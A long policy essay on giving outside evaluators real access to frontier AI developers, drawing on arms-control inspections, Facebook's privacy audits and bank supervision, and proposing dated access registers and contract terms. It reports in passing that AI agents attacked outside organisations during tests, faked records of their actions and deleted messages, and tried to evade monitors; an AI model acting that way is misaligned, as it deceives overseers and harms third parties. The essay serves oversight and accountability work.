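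Hardware cannot protect training methods once an evaluator understands them, because the evaluator keeps that knowledge. According to Reuters, a person familiar with past dealings said that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. One example is model architecture, which Reuters listed as off limits to METR at Anthropic. Instead of withholding such information entirely, a developer can limit how many people learn it, choose them carefully and bind them by contract. Some risk of a leak will remain, as it does with employees.

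A company could also use a successful enclave trial to argue for keeping evaluators out of its offices. Evaluators should resist that argument, because an enclave gives exact answers to questions both sides agreed on in advance, whereas the Hugging Face investigators had to read some transcripts before they could tell what was missing.

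## Does a right of access do any good if nobody uses it?

The European Commission gained the power to demand a model's weights in August 2026, and by early December it had announced no such demand. The power could still be effective, because a company that expects an inspection has a reason to behave well before one happens. Or it could have no effect, because using it costs so much that companies don't expect it to be used. The absence of announced demands fits either explanation.

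### When an unused right can deter

A company tempted to hide a problem weighs what it gains against what it might lose. Let G be the gain from hiding the problem, L the loss if an inspector finds it, q the chance of an inspection, and d the chance that an inspection finds the problem. Hiding stops paying when:

q × d × L > G

Suppose a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could save €30 million by hiding a problem, but would face the EU's maximum fine of 3% of turnover, or €300 million, if caught. If an inspection would find the problem half the time, the company should expect to lose money by hiding it only if it thinks the chance of an inspection is above 20%. If a shallow inspection would find the problem one time in ten, the company would break even on average by hiding it, even if an inspection were certain. These numbers are invented and leave out lost reputation, which may worry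 a company more than the fine.

An unused rule can still change behaviour. Some New York employers dropped hiring software while the city was barely enforcing its audit law. But a company will probably think an inspection less likely as years pass without one.

The number of inspections doesn't show whether an unused right of access is deterring misconduct or is ineffective. It helps to count the occasions when the holder had reason to inspect. If the holder has never had grounds for suspicion, the right may be working. If it has voiced suspicions in public and still not inspected, something else is holding it back. It may lack the staff or information to inspect, or the first user may face burdens that later users avoid, such as a court case over what the right means. None of this explains the thin results of the Digital Services Act, where researchers asked for data and platforms or regulators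 refused.

### Chemical weapons: 5,500 routine inspections and no challenges

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, has a much longer record than any AI law. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons routinely check what member states declare about their weapons stocks and chemical industry. According to the American Chemical Society, they carried out more than 5,500 inspections between April 1997 and June 2014, or roughly 320 a year. A member that suspects another of cheating can also request a "challenge inspection" at any site, declared or not. As of 2021, no member had requested one.

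Members did suspect violations. In the convention's first years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but never requested a challenge inspection. In April 2018, a gas attack on Douma, in Syria, killed about 43 people and injured more than 500. Two years later, *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still discussed the procedure as untried.

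Members used another route, an OPCW investigation team, which concluded that there were reasonable grounds to hold Syrian government forces responsible for attacks in March 2017. According to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, this was the first time the organisation's staff had formally charged a member with using chemical weapons. Because the staff made the charge, no single government had to make it.

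The prospect of a challenge inspection therefore didn't prevent the attacks in Syria. It may have restrained other governments, but when a state never cheats, there is no evidence of whether the prospect of inspection was the reason.

The cost of making an accusation helps to explain why nobody asked. Suppose a government values exposing a real breach at 100 and the inspection costs it 10. If the inspectors find nothing, it also loses A in embarrassment and retaliation. Asking is worthwhile only if its confidence s that there is a breach satisfies:

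s > (10 + A) / (100 + A)

A routine inspection doesn't accuse anyone, so A is zero and a 10% suspicion of a breach is enough. If A is 100, the government has to be 55% sure. Many real breaches would leave too little evidence for the government to be that sure.

Routine inspections don't fill this gap, because inspectors verify declarations and don't look for undeclared factories. The convention's designers expected the two kinds of inspection to reinforce each other, but members have used only the routine, cooperative kind.

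### Two special inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that civilian nuclear material isn't used in weapons, has a comparable power to demand a "special inspection" when routine checks aren't enough. The need for such inspections became obvious after the 1991 Gulf War, when it emerged that Iraq had pursued a weapons programme the agency had missed. In the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. Nuclear Inspection*, veteran inspector Leslie Thorne said the existing system "was never designed to uncover the Iraqi situation". Hans Blix, the agency's head, wanted to use special inspections and set up an office to compile information, since inspectors need some idea of where to look. A group of developing countries had resisted when he raised the subject in February 1991, and a resolution confirming the right took another year.

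Olli Heinonen, a former head of the agency's safeguards work, counted only two attempts. In May 1992 the agency received a request to check secret plutonium experiments from Romania's communist era. It reported the results that September, and hardly anyone noticed. Romania's new government had little reason to protect the regime it had replaced.

North Korea's inspection agreement took effect on 10 April 1992 and inspections began that May, according to the IAEA. The findings suggested that the country had concealed something in its declaration, as RFE/RL (2003) recounts. The agency then asked to see two buildings where it suspected nuclear waste was stored, and Time's *Bomb Brigades* reported that North Korea barred the agency's officials. According to the anti-nuclear group WISE, North Korea gave notice on 12 March 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, then suspended the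 withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect.

North Korea publicly refused to let the agency into the buildings, which gave other governments grounds to act. The agency could make the demand only because routine inspections had produced figures that didn't add up. Pressing the demand also nearly drove North Korea out of the treaty that gave inspectors any access there. An authority that saw this happen would hesitate to try again.

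### Facebook's clean assessments

The outside privacy assessments of Facebook had the opposite problem. They took place on schedule, and they missed the company's most notorious privacy failure.

To settle a privacy case with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection regulator, Facebook agreed to run a comprehensive privacy programme and have a "qualified, objective, independent" third party assess it every two years. The accounting firm PwC (2018) sets out these terms in its 2017 assessment, which became public through a freedom-of-information request by the privacy group EPIC. Assessments were due in 2013, 2015 and 2017. According to EPIC, the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica collected Facebook users' data between 2014 and 2016, within the period the assessments covered, and 87 million people were affected.

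PwC nevertheless concluded that Facebook's privacy controls had worked effectively throughout the two years to February 2017. Wccftech's *FTC and PwC's 2017 Privacy Audit of Facebook* points out that Facebook already knew of the misuse when PwC reported. Facebook may not have told PwC, but PwC also had little reason to look for misuse, because it based its opinion on the privacy programme as Facebook's managers had described it. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites former FTC lawyer Megan Gray's criticism that such assessments can be circular, with the assessor certifying a programme as reasonable because the company says it is.

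In the formula above, q was 1 and d was close to zero. The public was arguably worse off than with no assessment, because the FTC held a favorable one.

Press reports, not the assessments, prompted the FTC to reopen its investigation. MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019) reported that the agency was also reviewing its light-touch approach, which critics said let companies choose the terms of their own oversight. The Hill's *Latest audit faulted Facebook for failing to protect user privacy* describes PwC's next report, which did criticise the company, for instance over its privacy training, but came after the scandal was public.

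The FTC (2019) alleged, among other things, that Facebook had done too little about apps it knew were breaking its rules, and the company paid a $5 billion penalty. Under the new order, according to the FTC, an independent privacy committee of Facebook's board can now remove the assessor only with the agency's approval. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, has to certify compliance personally every quarter. A later assessment found gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's programme, MLex reported. The tougher terms may explain those findings, but after the scandal any assessor would have looked harder.

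### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic admits that its comparison of METR's team with resident bank examiners is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. The table shows how the two groups' powers differ.

| | Resident bank examiners | METR's team at Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides that they come | The government | Anthropic and METR |
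| What they can see | Internal systems and staff | Much the same, with some exclusions |
| What they can order | An end to a line of business, limits on growth, changes of management, in extreme cases closure | Nothing |
| What they can publish | Usually nothing | Findings on risks, incidents and practices, with redactions that METR can publicly dispute |

The list of examiners' powers comes from Julie Andersen Hill, a banking law expert and dean at the University of Wyoming. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report, quotes her as asking what evaluators are for without such powers. She argues that evaluators resemble an internal compliance department if the company picks them, controls what they see and can ignore them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) adds that Anthropic can throw METR out. METR has about 35 employees,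 against thousands at Anthropic, so even a team with legal powers would be stretched.

Albert Ziegler, whose team at the security company XBOW tests unreleased models, agrees that evaluators have no veto, but he told CNBC that they can still force a developer to make an informed decision before release. This modest claim is probably fair. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly aims to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. Closing that gap doesn't oblige anyone to act on what they learn. For example, Anthropic could lawfully have done nothing in response to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

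Legal powers don't guarantee action either. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 when depositors rushed to withdraw their money. A review published the next month by the Federal Reserve, the bank's main federal supervisor, found that supervisors had used their access to identify weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. Supervisors may now find it harder to use their powers. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that recent federal policies raise the bar for criticising banks, and that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap those policies.

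METR has one advantage over bank examiners, who normally have to keep their findings confidential, partly because a published warning could start the bank run it warned about. An AI developer has no depositors, so there is less reason to keep a warning about its models from the public.

### What carries over to AI

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act looks more like a challenge inspection than a routine one. The Commission can use it when a company's answers are insufficient or when it is investigating systemic risk, and both imply that something may be wrong. It has already had occasion to do so, because agents from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked outside organisations during tests. But the Commission will probably be slow to use the right, because independent experts are scarce and the first evaluation of an American company would anger the US government.

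It is too early to conclude that the right will go unused, though. North Korea gave notice of withdrawal ten months after the first inspections there, and the Commission has had only four months. The Commission is also in a stronger position than the IAEA was, because a company can escape EU law only by giving up the EU market.

The Commission could make its first evaluation easier to start by testing several companies' models for the same systemic risk, so that no company is singled out. It could then use the results to decide where to look more closely, as the IAEA did. It is less clear whether Article 92 would allow evaluations on a regular schedule, since each one needs one of the two legal grounds. Illinois avoids the problem by requiring an audit every year, so being audited doesn't imply that a company is suspected of anything.

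An annual audit could fail the way Facebook's assessments did. In Illinois, the developer picks the auditor. If the auditor relies on management's account of internal controls, the state could receive clean reports about a company with a serious problem. Jacob Krell, the security specialist who doubted that six people could audit Anthropic, has seen a milder version of this problem in other audits. He told Global Security Mag that auditors find real faults in the areas they have time to reach, and that the rest is "sampling error dressed up as assurance".

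A deadline can permit developers to release models before their evaluations are finished. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, commented on a proposed federal framework under which CAISI, the government's testing centre, would have to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. If companies released 20 models in a year and CAISI had the staff to finish 8 evaluations, the other 12 models would be released without a completed evaluation, and their developers would have broken no rule.

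## What records, scope terms and remedies make access effective?

When a developer releases a model before an outside evaluation has finished, readers usually can't tell whether the developer delivered the model late or the evaluator had too few people to test it in time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes outside evaluators as working without uniform rules and with much less power than the companies they assess. An evaluator can partly offset that imbalance with a contract that settles in advance what both sides will record, which questions the evaluator may pursue, and what happens if the company refuses a request.

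### What an access register contains

An access register is a dated list of everything the evaluator asked for and what happened to each request. No developer has announced keeping one jointly with an evaluator, though most of the contents already exist in emails and account logs. METR's published log of its GPT-5.1-Codex-Max test comes close to a register, since it gives the dates when checkpoints and answers arrived.

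| Field | What it holds | What a reader can work out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request | What the evaluator asked for, in its own words | Whether the company delivered something narrower |
| Date of request | The day the evaluator asked | When the delay began |
| Model version | The exact checkpoint, its tools and which safeguards were on | Whether the findings apply to the public model |
| Decision and reason | Granted, granted in part or refused, on what ground, and who decided | Whether the company applies its grounds consistently |
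| Date delivered | The first day on which the evaluator could use the material | The length of the delay |
| Days and queries used | Use, set against the limits | Whether access sat idle |
| Staff hours | Time the evaluator spent on the material | Whether the evaluator had enough people |
| Findings | All results, including inconclusive ones | Whether bad results disappeared later |
| Redactions | What the company removed, why, and which findings depend on it | How far to trust the published report |
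| Publication | Date and place, or the reason for none | Whether anyone outside can read the result |

The version field needs more than a model's name. According to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*, assessments of leading models increasingly need to disclose the system, its tools, the software that ran the test, the methods for drawing out the model's abilities, the available resources and the checks on the results. An evaluator who records these during the work won't have to reconstruct them for the report. Such disclosures are meant to let readers judge an evaluation's quality and limits and let other evaluators repeat it where feasible, according to *What information should AI evaluators share?* from Canada's innovation ministry (ISED).

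The version also determines how long a finding stays useful. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to state their assumptions and to expire automatically when one no longer holds. If an evaluator finds that a monitor catches 90% of one checkpoint's attempts to evade it, and the company then replaces the checkpoint, the register will show that nobody has tested the new one.

The last field matters even when the evaluator publishes nothing. According to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI alone decrypted and graded its own run in the double-blind test of Gemini in August 2026. It gave Google a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score. Readers who saw the entry "confidential report to the developer, no score published" would know that the test took place and that they aren't seeing the result.

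### Eight requests in thirty days

In this hypothetical register, two evaluators spend 30 working days at a developer and make eight requests. RC-1 is the version the developer plans to release.

| No. | Asked | Request | Version | Decision and reason | Delivered | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Day 1 | Queries to the model | RC-1 | Granted | Day 2 | 1 day |
| 2 | Day 1 | A helpful-only version | RC-1H | Granted | Day 9 | 8 days |
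| 3 | Day 3 | A search of the training data for examples that reward deception | RC-1 | Refused: trade secret | – | – |
| 4 | Day 4 | 2,000 random records of internal use | RC-1 | Granted in part: 500 records, which the company chose | Day 14 | 10 days |
| 5 | Day 6 | Activations | RC-1 | Granted | Day 26 | 20 days |
| 6 | Day 8 | A private interview with an engineer | – | Granted | Day 11 | 3 days |
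| 7 | Day 15 | An earlier checkpoint | RC-0 | No reply | – | – |
| 8 | Day 20 | Staff messages about a safety test | RC-1 | Refused: personal data | – | – |

The other half of the register covers the five requests that led to a delivery.

| No. | Days used, of days open | Queries used, of limit | Staff hours | Finding | Redaction | Published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20 of 29 | 60,000 of 100,000 | 160 | Hides its errors in 2% of runs | None | Yes |
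| 2 | 11 of 22 | 40,000 of 50,000 | 120 | Gives usable hacking advice | Sample prompts | Yes |
| 4 | 6 of 17 | – | 90 | Three incidents that the monitors missed | Details of the incidents | Yes |
| 5 | 5 of 5 | 10,000 of 10,000 | 60 | Inconclusive | None | Yes |
| 6 | 1 of 1 | – | 4 | Monitors were off for a weekend | Whole finding | No: the company wouldn't confirm it |

The delivery rate is 5 of 8, or 63%. If a partial delivery doesn't count, it is 4 of 8, or 50%.

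The five deliveries took 1, 3, 8, 10 and 20 days, a median of 8 days. This median leaves out the three requests that produced nothing, so a company could lower it by refusing every difficult request. Counting each undelivered request as an endless delay raises the median for all eight requests to 15 days, midway between the two middle values of 10 and 20.

The evaluators used 43 of the 74 days for which the five items were open (58%) and 110,000 of 160,000 queries (69%). They probably did not use more because they had almost no time left. Two people working eight hours a day for 30 days have 480 hours, and these two spent 434 of them (90%) on the material. The company could truthfully announce that its evaluators had left two-fifths of their access unused, but that would omit the limit on their time.

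The evaluators used the activations on all five days they had them. They had asked for them on day 6 but got only 5 of the 25 days they wanted, and the result was inconclusive. A high rate of use can mean that the material arrived late and the evaluators had little time to use it.

### A record that nobody can change unnoticed

The company and the evaluator should both be able to add entries to the register, because the company knows who refused a request and why, and the evaluator knows how many hours it worked and what it found. Each should also keep a complete copy. A separate copy is especially important when the evaluator works on a company laptop, because the evaluator loses access to the register if the company switches off the laptop.

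AI agents might also alter the record. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents faked records of their actions and tried to delete messages. In a post of 6 October, METR argues that developers should treat the tools that log AI systems' actions as security-critical, because the systems are starting to cover up misbehaviour. A copy kept outside the company's network is out of the agents' reach as well.

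Chaining the entries makes later changes detectable. A hash function is a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. To chain a register, the software calculates each fingerprint from the new entry and the fingerprint before it:

new fingerprint = hash(previous fingerprint, new entry)

In a toy version, each entry is a number, and each new fingerprint is the remainder after dividing 31 × (previous fingerprint) + entry by 997. Starting from zero, the entries 12, 45 and 7 give the fingerprints 12, 417 and 970. If someone later changes the first entry from 12 to 13, the fingerprints become 13, 448 and 934, so the last one no longer matches even though the last entry is unchanged.

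A second change that brings the toy fingerprint back to 970 is easy to find by hand, but nobody knows a practical way to do that with a modern hash function such as SHA-256. The company could still change an entry and recalculate every fingerprint after it. A reader who had only the company's copy would not notice, but the evaluator would, because its own last fingerprint would differ.

A single fingerprint is enough to prove that something changed, but the evaluator needs the full copy to prove what the entry previously contained. A regulator or another neutral body could hold only the fingerprints and determine which copy is genuine without learning anything confidential.

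The chain protects entries only after someone makes them, so it can't correct a false entry or reveal a spoken request that nobody wrote down. The contract can address part of this by providing that a request counts as made once either side records it, and that the other side must then answer.

Companies may worry that a full register would reveal unreleased models or supply evidence for a lawsuit. They could keep the entries confidential and publish only the totals, with the method for calculating them fixed in advance.

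### A list of items or a question to pursue

A scope clause can list the materials an evaluator may see, or it can name a question the evaluator may investigate using any relevant material. The first stage of Apollo Research's project at OpenAI, for example, comes with a list of materials.

An access agreement that lists specific records is easy to enforce, because anyone can check whether each item arrived, but it limits the evaluator to material that somebody thought of when the parties signed. An agreement that covers any records relevant to a question, such as "Did training reward the model for hiding mistakes?", includes records the evaluator has never heard of. However, the two sides may then argue about what is relevant, and the company knows better than the evaluator what exists.

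An access contract can state the question to be evaluated, give a starting list of records, and require the company to name any relevant records it withholds. US lawyers normally have a similar duty when they withhold privileged documents from the other side: they must list what they are withholding and why. With such a list, an evaluator would at least know what to dispute.

OpenAI's September 2026 principles for outside assessments define a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. The claim should state the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. A safety case combines several claims into an argument that the company manages a risk adequately. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also proposes that evaluators try to verify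 or falsify developers' safety claims, specifically those about models that covertly work against their developers.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack, thinks it is too early to talk about "auditing". Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) says that companies don't usually make structured claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark. She thinks developers should make the evidence itself public so that more people can judge it.

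The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Testing a claim gives an evaluator a clear task and makes failure visible, which is valuable when an assessment lasts six weeks or four months. But the company writes the claims, so it can leave out the risk that worries it most. A contract that let the evaluator add its own claims would answer much of Cotra's objection about scope, though not her point that the evidence should be public. METR's experience with Anthropic's redactions in November suggests that publication will be harder to secure than the right to add claims.

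### Samples, detours, interviews and internal models

Whoever chooses the sample largely determines what it can prove. Suppose a company has 100,000 records of internal use and 50 of them contain serious misconduct. The chance that a random sample of n records includes at least one of the 50 is about:

1 − (1 − n/100,000)⁵⁰

The chance is 64% for the 2,000 records the hypothetical evaluators asked for. It would be 22% for the 500 they received if the company had drawn them at random. Since the company picked them, the chance could be anything, including zero. The evaluators found three incidents but can't estimate how many more there are.

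A company might also see which records the evaluator has drawn and remove an awkward one before handing them over. To prevent this, the company first lists every record and gives the evaluator a fingerprint of the list and of each record. The evaluator then draws numbers from the list at random. The company could still leave a record off the list, but it would have to do so before knowing whether the evaluator would ask for it.

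Evaluators also need a way to follow up on what they find. OpenAI's terms for the August investigation did not cover whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, even though the company had known of similar behaviour since May. Brundage and colleagues recommend a standard audit process in which auditors choose their own methods, define their measures and adjust the scope as problems emerge. A contract could require the company to either extend the scope or refuse in writing when the evaluator finds evidence of a serious risk outside it.

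METR asked for private interviews with staff in a proposal of 14 October 2026, Reuters reported. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it by other means. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes. This term would be stronger if OpenAI's failure to answer within, say, five days counted as declining.

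Scope clauses often name particular models, but a company that trains three models in four months can replace the named one before the evaluator has finished with it. Brundage and colleagues want audits to include models that a company uses only internally, because a system can cause harm without ever reaching the public. A scope defined by use would last longer. It might cover any model that can act on the company's systems without a person approving each step.

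This term has a precedent in METR's assessment of internal AI agents at four companies in early 2026. METR wrote that the process gave it more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than earlier outside evaluations had. It called for regular assessments of this kind across the industry and tentatively planned another for late 2026.

### When the company says no

Putting a refusal in writing takes the company a few minutes and gives the evaluator something to answer. The word "proprietary" is hard to dispute, but if the company explains that a file contains the formula for the training reward, the evaluator can propose a solution, such as letting one person read the file on site. Written reasons also let evaluators compare refusals. If a company withholds training data from one evaluator as a trade secret in March and gives the same data to a friendlier evaluator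 in June, the two evaluators can prove the inconsistency by comparing their records.

Deadlines matter because evaluations are short. Suppose the contract in the example had given the company five working days to deliver and had extended access by one day for each day of delay. The activations came 15 days after that deadline, so the evaluators would have kept them until day 45 and had 20 days to work with them instead of five. The extension would not have required a judge or proof of bad faith. But it would not help if the model went on sale on day 31. Only the developer's own policy or a regulator can delay a launch.

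Transluce can take a dispute over access as far as OpenAI's board-level safety committee, but not outside the company. An outside arbitrator, bound by the same secrecy as the evaluator, could look at the disputed record and decide whether it is relevant and whether there is a safe way to show it. To keep a dispute from using up the time for the evaluation, the arbitrator could have three days to choose between one written proposal from each side, which would give both sides a reason to propose something moderate.

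An evaluator whose request fails needs to be able to tell the public which question it could not assess. A customer or legislator who reads "We could not assess whether training rewarded deception, because the company refused a search of the training data" knows exactly what to ask the company next, while "Our access was limited in some respects" is nearly useless. Apollo's two reports on OpenAI will cover questions that Apollo could not assess, and OpenAI may not remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

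Contracts should also let the evaluator publish its finished work if the company ends the assessment early, and disclose that the company did so. Otherwise a company could avoid a bad report by ending the assessment before the report exists.

Apollo Research argues in its principles that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings have little influence on development decisions. Access terms cannot ensure that influence, but a contract can at least require a written response to each finding, with a date by which the company will act or an explanation of why it won't.

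### What a contract can enforce

The parties can write all of these remedies into a contract, and the most useful are those that work without a court. If a company broke its promise of access, a judge would usually ask what the evaluator had lost, and an evaluator that charges no fee has lost little that a court can measure. A six-week assessment would also be over long before the hearing. Automatic extensions, a guaranteed right to publish a refusal of access, and an arbitrator with a short deadline all avoid both problems.

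But a contract binds only those who sign it. It can't make a developer sign, require a rival to accept the same terms, or impose duties on a cloud provider or contractor that holds the records. A company can promise an evaluator that it won't punish employees who speak openly, but those employees may be unable to enforce the promise because they aren't party to it. A contract for this year's assessment also doesn't oblige the company to invite the same evaluator next year.

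Closing these gaps requires a regulator. The European Commission can compel access to general-purpose models and fine a company that refuses. A regulator could also set minimum terms for private evaluations, so that a developer who accepts a strict clause isn't at a disadvantage. It could also hold the unredacted report and the register's fingerprints.

Brundage and colleagues also propose an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US listed companies. It would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. This oversight would discourage companies from shopping for a lenient auditor and auditors from being lenient. It would do little to help a good auditor whom a company had denied access, because its sanctions apply to auditors, not companies.

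### Money, conflicts of interest and people

A company can weaken an evaluator that depends on its money, even if it grants every request the evaluator makes. METR is funded by donations and accepts no funding from AI companies. It also declines donations made or directed by employees of frontier developers. It discloses any remaining conflict in the relevant report.

METR accepts large quantities of free tokens from AI companies, and an evaluator whose free computing stopped halfway through an assessment would have to stop too. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company under evaluation or depend on it financially or operationally. An embedded evaluator who uses the company's laptop, office and models depends on it operationally every day. The parties can reduce the risk by fixing the computing budget at the start, so that the company can't adjust it once findings appear.

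METR also has a small contract to advise the European AI Office on loss-of-control risks. The money doesn't come from a developer, so it gives METR no reason to be lenient, but an engineer at Anthropic or OpenAI might talk less freely to an evaluator that also works for the regulator. METR's confidentiality rules limit what it can pass on, and disclosing the contract lets both sides take it into account.

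Few evaluators can raise money as METR does. In August 2026 METR announced commitments of about $71 million from the previous six months. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had estimated that each of its main lines of work could make excellent use of about $5 million in 2026. At that rate, the new commitments would fund about 14 lines of work for a year, although donors may have spread the money over several years.

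Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* argues that philanthropy is too small and unpredictable, and proposes that the leading companies pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, would bring together the founding members and provide the first money. Pooling would make an evaluator's income depend less on how any one company reacts to a harsh report. If four companies contribute equally and one withdraws over a report, the fund loses a quarter of its income, whereas an evaluator paid directly by that company could lose all of it. But the Forum has argued that assessors should see only the minimum necessary, so it would be a poor choice to decide who gets the grants. Fixed contributions for several years and a board without company members would do more for independence than the pooling itself.

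Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors disclose their financial relationships and that staff observe a cooling-off period when they move between the industry and an audit firm, in either direction. The field is small, and many of those who know how to test a frontier model learned it by working for a developer. A one-year break, for example, would take scarce expertise out of use for a year each time someone moved. A rule that kept people away only from their former employer would remove the most obvious conflict and lose less of that expertise.

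Staff may already be scarcer than money. METR lists 27 technical staff, so its six people at Anthropic, if all of them are technical, make up more than a fifth of that group. Teams of six at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would need 30 people, more than METR's entire technical staff. Evaluation organizations also draw on the same people. Ryan Greenblatt represented Redwood Research in the Hugging Face investigation, and METR now lists him among its own staff. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia and subcontract to one another, which would share existing expertise without adding to it. Training new evaluators will take years, and for now companies that grant access compete for the same few teams.

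### Four proposals

METR's October proposals go furthest on access. METR asked for private interviews, employee-like access to code, timely publication, and openness about access limits and redactions. It hoped to do this work itself, so it had an interest in generous terms, but it had also just spent a summer learning what was missing.

The AI Evaluator Forum's standard sets minimum operating conditions, which helps evaluators compare offers. The forum is an industry group, and its chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, which will apply the standard to its own pilot at OpenAI. The standard works only if evaluators turn down work that doesn't meet it, which is hard when access is rare and the job may then go to someone less strict.

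Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves but leave most contract terms to the parties. They recommend the first level for all frontier developers and say the companies closest to the state of the art should aim for the second soon. The second level involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a review of the whole organisation instead of one model. They also recommend that audit reports have a standard structure and go unredacted to boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. METR's work at Anthropic looks closer to the second level than the first.

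OpenAI's principles are the only one of the four proposals from a developer. OpenAI says access should enable assessors to "challenge our assumptions" and identify risks the company may have missed. It wants assessors to examine its safety cases, including whether teams followed the conditions in them, and to test its safeguards with grey-box access. According to Constantin, a developer would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions. Both are reasonable if they have limits. A developer needs a few weeks to fix a vulnerability that criminals could exploit, but without a fixed end date, it could delay publication indefinitely.

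The proposals differ most over who controls the inquiry. METR and Brundage et al. would let the evaluator widen it, while OpenAI starts from claims the developer has made. The agreements of late 2026 include elements of both approaches.

| Term | Proposed by | Adopted so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access comparable to an employee's | METR | METR at Anthropic, with exclusions |
| Private staff interviews | METR | No announced agreement guarantees them |
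| Openness about redactions | METR | METR at Anthropic can dispute them in public; Apollo at OpenAI can explain their effect |
| Openness about limits on access | METR | METR at Anthropic; Apollo and Transluce at OpenAI |
| Evaluator chooses methods and adjusts the scope | Brundage and colleagues | In part: METR at OpenAI, within one training run |
| Models used only internally | Brundage and colleagues | METR's assessment of four companies; Transluce at OpenAI |
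| Accreditation of auditors | Brundage and colleagues | In part: California will designate auditors, but no developer has to hire one |
| Oversight of auditors by a dedicated body | Brundage and colleagues | Only proposed |
| Assessment of safety claims | OpenAI, Apollo Research | Apollo at OpenAI |
| Time to fix faults before publication | OpenAI | In part: signatories of the EU's Code may delay publication, usually by no more than 30 business days |

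No agreement that a developer has announced includes fixed deadlines for delivery, an appeal to someone outside the company or a shared register. These terms would reveal no trade secrets, but they would produce dated evidence of how a company treats its evaluators. A developer can usually replace an evaluator that insists on them, so they will probably spread only if several evaluators demand them together or a regulator requires them.
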